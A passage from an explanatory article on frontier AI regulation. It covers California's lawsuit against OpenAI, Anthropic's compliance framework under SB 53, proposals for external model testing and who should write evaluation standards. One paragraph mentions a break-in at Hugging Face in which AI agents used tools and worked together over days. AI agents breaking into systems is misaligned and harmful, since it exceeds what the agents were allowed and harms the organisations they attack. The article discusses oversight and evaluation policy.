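Older laws may prove more powerful. In a November lawsuit, California accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. The state says OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The state also wants court orders and the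 surrender of any profits from misconduct, which could cost OpenAI much more.

Dario Amodei has asked for laws that would go further. Under his proposal, developers would have to assess risks before they train a frontier model or let employees use it. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and regulators could block both public releases and internal training, according to Mathur. This would be the first time anyone outside the company had that power. Regulators would need enough expertise to use it well and enough independence not to approve everything.

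### Anthropic's two documents

Critics accuse Anthropic of promising less once a law, SB 53, made its framework binding. Shortly before the law took effect in January 2026, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher calls the new document significantly thinner because it defines levels of risk but doesn't attach binding safeguards to them. In her view, Anthropic made only its vague commitments legally enforceable and kept the detailed ones in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

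Gallagher finds this especially disappointing because Anthropic had supported SB 53. At the time, the company suggested that the law would make every developer explain how it evaluates and reduces risks.

When Anthropic published its compliance document in December 2025, it said the document would be its framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect what Anthropic considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. OpenAI likewise says that its Preparedness Framework, unlike its legal document, includes practices beyond current legal requirements.

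Having two documents is reasonable because a company that could be fined for missing any of its own targets would probably set easier ones, and the public would lose the more ambitious policy. The company might also stop admitting lapses if each admission could lead to a fine.

But this argument also supports Gallagher's main complaint. If a company will make its best promises only when nobody can enforce them, the law has not made those promises binding. Anthropic could address the complaint by moving a few of its most important safeguards, such as its existing protections against biological misuse, into the compliance document.

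### Who should write the standard

An auditor can only check a company's conduct against a standard, so a company that writes itself an easy standard will pass. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with its new document, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. She therefore thinks independent audits alone won't solve the problem.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, sees an advantage in SB 53's lack of detailed requirements. According to Gallagher, Ball argues that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should take the lead.

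The recent history of testing partly supports him. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and only asked them questions. A law that permanently required those tests would have done little to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents used tools and worked together for days.

OpenAI's proposal for industry-wide capability limits has a similar weakness, because the company wants to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A developer could therefore stay within such a limit while making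 its model much more capable.

Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical standards, but objects to leaving them to the companies that must meet them. She points to financial accounting in the United States, where a nonprofit board of experts writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have suggested a version for AI. The government would define the results it wants, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop the methods. Competition could bring better tests, but developers might choose the most lenient body, so the government would have to be willing to withdraw these bodies' licences.

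Ball's objection applies mainly to the content of tests. The best way to measure hacking ability may change within months, but a requirement to finish the test before the decision would not go out of date. The same is true of requirements to name the person who can stop a release, keep the transcripts and show them to an outsider whom the company can't dismiss. A legislature could fix these duties in law and let an expert body update the tests every few months.

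Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards organisation by early 2027, with the working title Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could update its tests quickly and would have access to the best technical knowledge. But the companies would be writing the standard they are judged by, unless they gave outsiders enough votes to adopt a test that one of the companies' own models would fail.
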